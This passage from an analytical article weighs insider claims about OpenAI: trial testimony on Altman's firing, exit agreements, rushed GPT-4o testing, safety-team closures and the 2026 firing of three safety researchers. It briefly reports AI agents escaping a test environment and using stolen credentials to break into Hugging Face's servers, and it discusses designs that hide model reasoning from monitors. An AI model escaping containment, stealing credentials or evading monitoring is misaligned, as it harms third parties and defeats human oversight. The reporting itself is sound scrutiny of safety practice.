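Lawyers on both sides also showed Sutskever the excerpt Hagey published in the Wall Street Journal. He said he had not talked to Hagey and did not know who had. His testimony was therefore a useful check on the excerpt, because two of the sentences Eddy read to him described his own thoughts.

Hagey had written that Sutskever was waiting for the board's dynamics to change so that Altman could be replaced. Sutskever testified that this was correct. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and a run of departures had produced one. Hagey had also written that the reaction to the firing astounded Sutskever because he had expected OpenAI's employees to cheer. He corrected this, saying he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

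The error is small, and Hagey was right that he had misjudged the staff. But Hagey's source made the story more dramatic, which can happen when a reporter learns a person's thoughts from somebody else. Other passages in the books that describe what someone was thinking may be exaggerated in the same way.

Eddy then asked Sutskever how long he had been considering Altman's removal. "At least a year," he said, though he objected to the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible for most of that time. News outlets covered his repetition of the point at trial, but their accounts differed. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) first reported that he spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, then in its second paragraph that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. A CNN report in Wang (2026), *Musk v. Altman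 live updates*, said he gathered evidence for "months". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* mentioned only that he had thought about his concerns for a year.

Sutskever's deposition fits Bloomberg's version best. He said that he collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them, and that only his thoughts of removing Altman went back a year or more before the firing. This matters because a year spent building a secret file would suggest a campaign, while a year of doubts followed by a request from the board would not. Bloomberg Government seems to have made a mistake elsewhere, however. It reported that Murati recalled Musk "creating chaos" among the executives, while Khaleej Times reported that she said this about Altman. Her 2022 list of complaints makes Altman the more likely target.

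### The talks with Anthropic

Sutskever's deposition also described the merger talks with Anthropic. He said Toner told the other directors on a call about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. A second call followed with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. They were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the proposal went no further. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" of it than he was.

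Eddy had first asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy and that foundation's links to Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband. The questions implied that Toner had favoured a rival. But Sutskever said he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. The calls also came after the vote, so even a complete account of them would not show why the directors had fired Altman.

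At trial he again confirmed that the talks took place. He was on both calls, so he is a good witness that they happened, but repeating his account under oath does not corroborate it. His impression that Toner was the most supportive director is unverified and much weaker evidence, since it depends on how he read other people during a chaotic weekend, and he had strong feelings about the subject.

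Sutskever was himself critical of Toner. He thought her paper praising Anthropic was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and said he had at one point expressed support for removing her from the board. He had discussed this with Altman but did not remember the specifics. In Hagey's account, Altman falsely told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner gone. Sutskever's poor memory of their discussion weakens that story, one of the stronger ones against Altman, but doesn't contradict it.

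### The directors and the safety researcher

McCauley, who had been on the board since 2018, testified that the directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman: his resistance to oversight, his lies, and the complaints of senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She knew firsthand what Altman told the board. She also described a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty, but the directors had been hearing about that from other people. When Molo questioned Altman the following week, he cited a former director's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying", which made her secondhand report sound more like an eyewitness account.

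A fourth director from Altman's time, Shivon Zilis, had left the board earlier in 2023. She testified that several incidents made her worry about his candour. One was a proposal that OpenAI buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. She said the deal came "super out of left field" and gave her a bad feeling. But the two men had disclosed their interests to the board and did not vote on the deal, so the example calls into question Altman's judgement more than his honesty. Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children. Eddy repeatedly confronted her with passages from her deposition that seemed to differ from her answers in court, and got her to concede that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

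Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products over her years there. In 2024 she worked on its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Late that year the company told her that it was dissolving her team and would dissolve the Superalignment team too. It offered the staff a chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left.

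On cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked her whether developing AI required huge amounts of computing power, such as Microsoft supplied. She accepted that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The exchange showed a disagreement about strategy but did not weaken her account of the team's closure. She has firsthand knowledge of what happened to her own job and team, and her evidence supports the complaint that OpenAI gave safety work less priority, though it does not bear on whether Altman lied to anyone.

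### Altman's answers

Molo began his cross-examination on 12 May by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said he believed so. When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman replied, "I'm sure there are some times in ..." as Myrow (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*. Almost anyone would have to give that answer, and Altman admitted nothing about OpenAI by giving it.

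Molo then listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had sworn that Altman lied to them or misled them. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Sworn accusations from four people who each had some direct dealings with Altman are serious, but they do not all concern the same lie. Where Sutskever was repeating Murati, for example, their testimony counts as a single account.

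Altman refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying. He attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, much as WilmerHale had. He said there had been "misunderstandings" and "I was not trying to deceive the board". This denies intent but leaves open the possibility that he told the directors things that were untrue. Someone who had carelessly misreported the DSB's approvals could truthfully say the same.

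Bret Taylor, who chairs the board that kept Altman on, also testified that week. *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026) reports that Taylor described a February 2025 takeover offer for OpenAI from a group led by Musk's company xAI. Taylor said the offer surprised him because for-profit investors were trying to buy the nonprofit that Musk said he was protecting. His testimony helped Altman by casting doubt on Musk's motives, but it has no bearing on what Altman told Murati or the old board.

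### What the verdict decided

On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to the Associated Press's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" supporting the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

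The jury decided whether Musk had sued in time, not whether his complaint had merit, as Goldman (2026) explained in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The time limit was three years and Musk sued in 2024, so the jurors had to decide, roughly, whether he could have brought his claims before 2021. The disputed conversations about GPT-4 Turbo and the board took place later, so jurors could have voted the same way whether or not they believed Murati's testimony.

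A win for Musk would have settled little more about the insiders' accounts. His claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and jurors could have upheld both without deciding whether Altman had misled Murati about a lawyer's opinion. Musk has said he will appeal, but the obvious issue for a higher court is whether he sued in time.

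## What documents and company replies settled

The verdict did little to confirm or refute the insiders' accounts. Outside court, former staff gave reporters some of OpenAI's documents, and the company publicly answered several accusations, sometimes conceding part of them. These documents and concessions settled more about the contracts OpenAI gave departing employees than about any other subject.

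### The exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reporter Kelsey Piper described the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars.

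Daniel Kokotajlo, whose job at OpenAI was to forecast AI progress, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. In a June New York Times story, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he said he had about $1.7 million at stake. This was most of what he owned, and he had been prepared to give it up.

Altman responded on X to Piper's first report. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity and said OpenAI had never used it. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". His acknowledgement confirms, independently of Piper's sources, that the provision existed.

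Altman's claim of ignorance soon looked doubtful. The following Wednesday, Piper published papers that he and his deputies had signed. Business Insider reported that Altman's signature was on incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. Those documents gave the company broad powers to take equity back. Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon had signed a separate letter telling departing staff that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep what they had earned. Brad Lightcap had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Piper also found that OpenAI had pressed people to sign within seven days, although the letter allowed 60.

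Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that the papers suggested Altman did know about the clawback terms. The papers don't quite prove it, because chief executives sign many documents they haven't read. But a California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", so this was not standard wording that anyone would skim past. If Altman knew nothing, he missed the terms in his own papers, and three senior colleagues didn't mention the terms in theirs. OpenAI said its leaders had noticed the problem in February 2024, yet Piper found the same language in papers Lightcap signed as late as 29 April. It is hard to believe that Altman didn't know, but nobody has produced a message or a witness to show that he did.

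OpenAI then said it would drop the non-disparagement clauses and release former employees from them, except where the promise bound both sides. In a memo to former staff, which CNBC saw, the company wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", and several recipients publicly confirmed receiving it. OpenAI still had another kind of leverage, because staff can turn their equity into cash mainly through sales that the company organises. Piper reported that when some people resisted the first threat, OpenAI threatened to exclude them from those sales.

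The agreements also affect how to read everything else the insiders have said. Before May 2024, a former employee who had signed one could lose a fortune by criticising OpenAI. Former staff stayed silent in November 2023, when the directors badly needed people to back them up, but their silence is almost no evidence that they had nothing to report.

### The testing of GPT-4o

OpenAI also conceded part of a complaint about GPT-4o, the model it released in May 2024. GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply a new testing protocol for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited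 staff to a launch party before the tests began.

A representative of the testing team confirmed that the tests had taken a single week. He said the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it", but maintained that a week had been enough. By his account, the team held dry runs in the weeks before and had human evaluators in several cities ready to start. The team also warned the company's Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to review the results. In April he and company leaders, including Murati, had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version that the team had already tested.

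OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the launch had been stressful but the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", and promised more time in future. Fortune (2024), also citing unnamed sources, reported that testing took nine days. The two figures may differ because they are based on different starting points, but the difference hardly matters because OpenAI's own representative accepts the shorter one.

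The compressed schedule is therefore confirmed, but whether the tests missed anything is unverified. To check, an outsider would need the results and the scorecard that went to the advisory group. Even the employees who complained had expected the model to pass. William Saunders, a former research engineer, has described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work at OpenAI, but he resigned in February 2024, before these tests, so he has firsthand knowledge only of earlier launches.

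### The promise to the Superalignment team

OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power and given the team four years to reach its goal, Fortune (2024) reported in the week that Sutskever and Leike left. Leike complained on leaving that the team had been short of resources and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month, Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered the computing power.

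Leike co-led the team, so he knew firsthand whether it could get the computing power it requested, but he was less well placed to know its share of the company's total. Altman and Brockman replied to him in a joint note on X, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). They wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy" and reaffirmed their commitment to safety. Neither statement addressed the complaint about how much computing power the team received.

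OpenAI had four years to hand over the computing power, but it broke up the team before they were up. A defender of the company therefore can't argue that it was saving most of the power for the end. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had already redistributed the team's members, though Rosie Campbell's testimony put the closure later that year. How much computing power the team received while it existed is unverified. OpenAI could settle that by publishing a single percentage, although it may have commercial reasons to keep its computing budget private.

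Campbell's account of her own team's closure has better support. In October 2024, well before she testified, AGI Readiness team leader Miles Brundage announced that OpenAI was disbanding the team and moving its staff to other teams, according to Fortune. Fortune also reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the months before August 2024.

A similar dispute arose in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said the research leaders for cyber, biological and other risks all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. This was close to the newspaper's account, so the two sides disagreed mostly about the word "disbanded".

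Two years earlier, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* had described how technology companies tend to treat such teams. Executives lose enthusiasm and cut funding, some staff speak out, and the company then dissolves the team in a reorganisation and announces that its work is now everybody's responsibility. OpenAI's record fits that description fairly well, but an organisation chart can't show whether the people now doing the work do it worse.

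### The India test and the startup fund

In the same New York Times story, Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the Deployment Safety Board's approval first. He also said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

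Kokotajlo's account was secondhand on both important points, since he was relaying what colleagues believed about the model and what someone had told him about the approval. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed the claims and told the Times that the India tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

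Microsoft did test a chatbot in India. On 23 November 2022 a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not authenticate the exchange, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. A spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 "based on earlier models". The statement fits Shaw's denial for the first tests, but it doesn't identify the model in use two years later, when the complaint appeared.

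It is also unclear why the predecessor board Shaw mentioned would have approved GPT-4 in 2023, since Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) included the model among those reviewed under the DSB's 2021 procedures. The board may simply have changed its name. Microsoft did not say in the paper whether the review came before or after any test on the public.

Kokotajlo's claim was unverified when the Times published its story. Hagey's 2025 account, which includes the test among the directors' grievances, made it more credible. Windows Central, apparently summarising her report, wrote that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India and that Altman had not shared this information. But Hagey's sources and Kokotajlo may have heard about the test from the same OpenAI employees. Microsoft's logs would show which model answered users in November 2022, and the DSB's files would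 show when it gave its approval.

Another of the grievances in Hagey's excerpt was Altman's ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a retrospective on the company, lists the fund among the matters on which directors thought Altman had withheld information. Corporate filings can establish who owned the fund, but not what Altman told the board about it. Zilis testified that Altman and Brockman did disclose their interests in Helion. Board minutes recording a similar disclosure about the fund would count strongly in Altman's favour. Without them, the claim that he kept his ownership from the directors is unverified.

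### The researchers fired in 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni is the newest of these disputes and the one with the fewest public documents. It came after OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers to find information they needed for a task. METR published a detailed report on the break-in in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

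On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) repeated the allegation from earlier reports, so they do not corroborate it.

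The three replied on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and in posts on X. Korbak said the company told him in a meeting, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini reported.

Balesni had been working with other AI companies on commitments to keep advanced models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read that text for signs of misbehaviour unless developers adopt designs that hide it. According to the letter, Balesni checked with his managers, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported the work.

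Wang's case concerns access to an executive's email, not outside groups. OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. She then opened a sensitive email by accident, and says she told the executive within minutes.

According to these explanations, Balesni did send material to outsiders and Wang did open an email that was not meant for her, so the two sides disagree less about what happened than about whether the rules allowed it. OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies", but Korbak and colleagues write that in the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". Dated copies of those policies would help show who is right.

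OpenAI answered on 9 October with an internal memo and a public statement. It called the conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. This explanation is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard in the meeting. Korbak says OpenAI gave him nothing in writing, so his account of its reason depends on his word.

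Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, summarised the researchers' position as a claim that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety. Balesni and Wang said something close to that on X. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", and Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns could be next. The three researchers were more guarded in their joint letter. They recalled that they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly" until the week of the firings, and complained that OpenAI had suddenly made conduct it used to treat as normal grounds for dismissal.

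On 1 September The Information had published an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model and the worry that it was harder to monitor. After that leak, OpenAI's managers may have become stricter about contacts they had previously encouraged, without meaning to punish anyone. The three deny being the source and say the article damaged their own work, which would have given them a reason not to leak the information. The letter also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which popularised a term Wang had coined. If OpenAI was punishing people for speaking up, it picked out very few of them, though it may have chosen people whose work gave them unusual contact with outsiders.

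Wang also wrote that they were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". In 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher and ally of Sutskever, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team, for alleged leaking. The Information reported that it was not clear what they had leaked. Two such episodes could mean that OpenAI gets rid of inconvenient safety staff, or only that it is strict about confidentiality. Safety researchers often have to talk to outside experts, so strict confidentiality rules would also lead the company to fire more of them than of other employees.

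Reporters have established who lost their jobs, roughly when, and what work they did, but not what information left the company, who had approved its release, or why OpenAI chose dismissal over a warning. As of early December 2026, the dispute appears unchanged since October, with both explanations of the firings unverified. METR could say what Korbak sent it, and a written IT request from Wang, if one exists, would support her account.

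OpenAI's treatment of METR may also provide some evidence. On 12 September Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and the three fear that OpenAI will use their firing as an excuse to break that promise. Their explanation that OpenAI fired Korbak to keep outside auditors away will look more plausible if the company cuts METR off, and less plausible if it keeps the promise.
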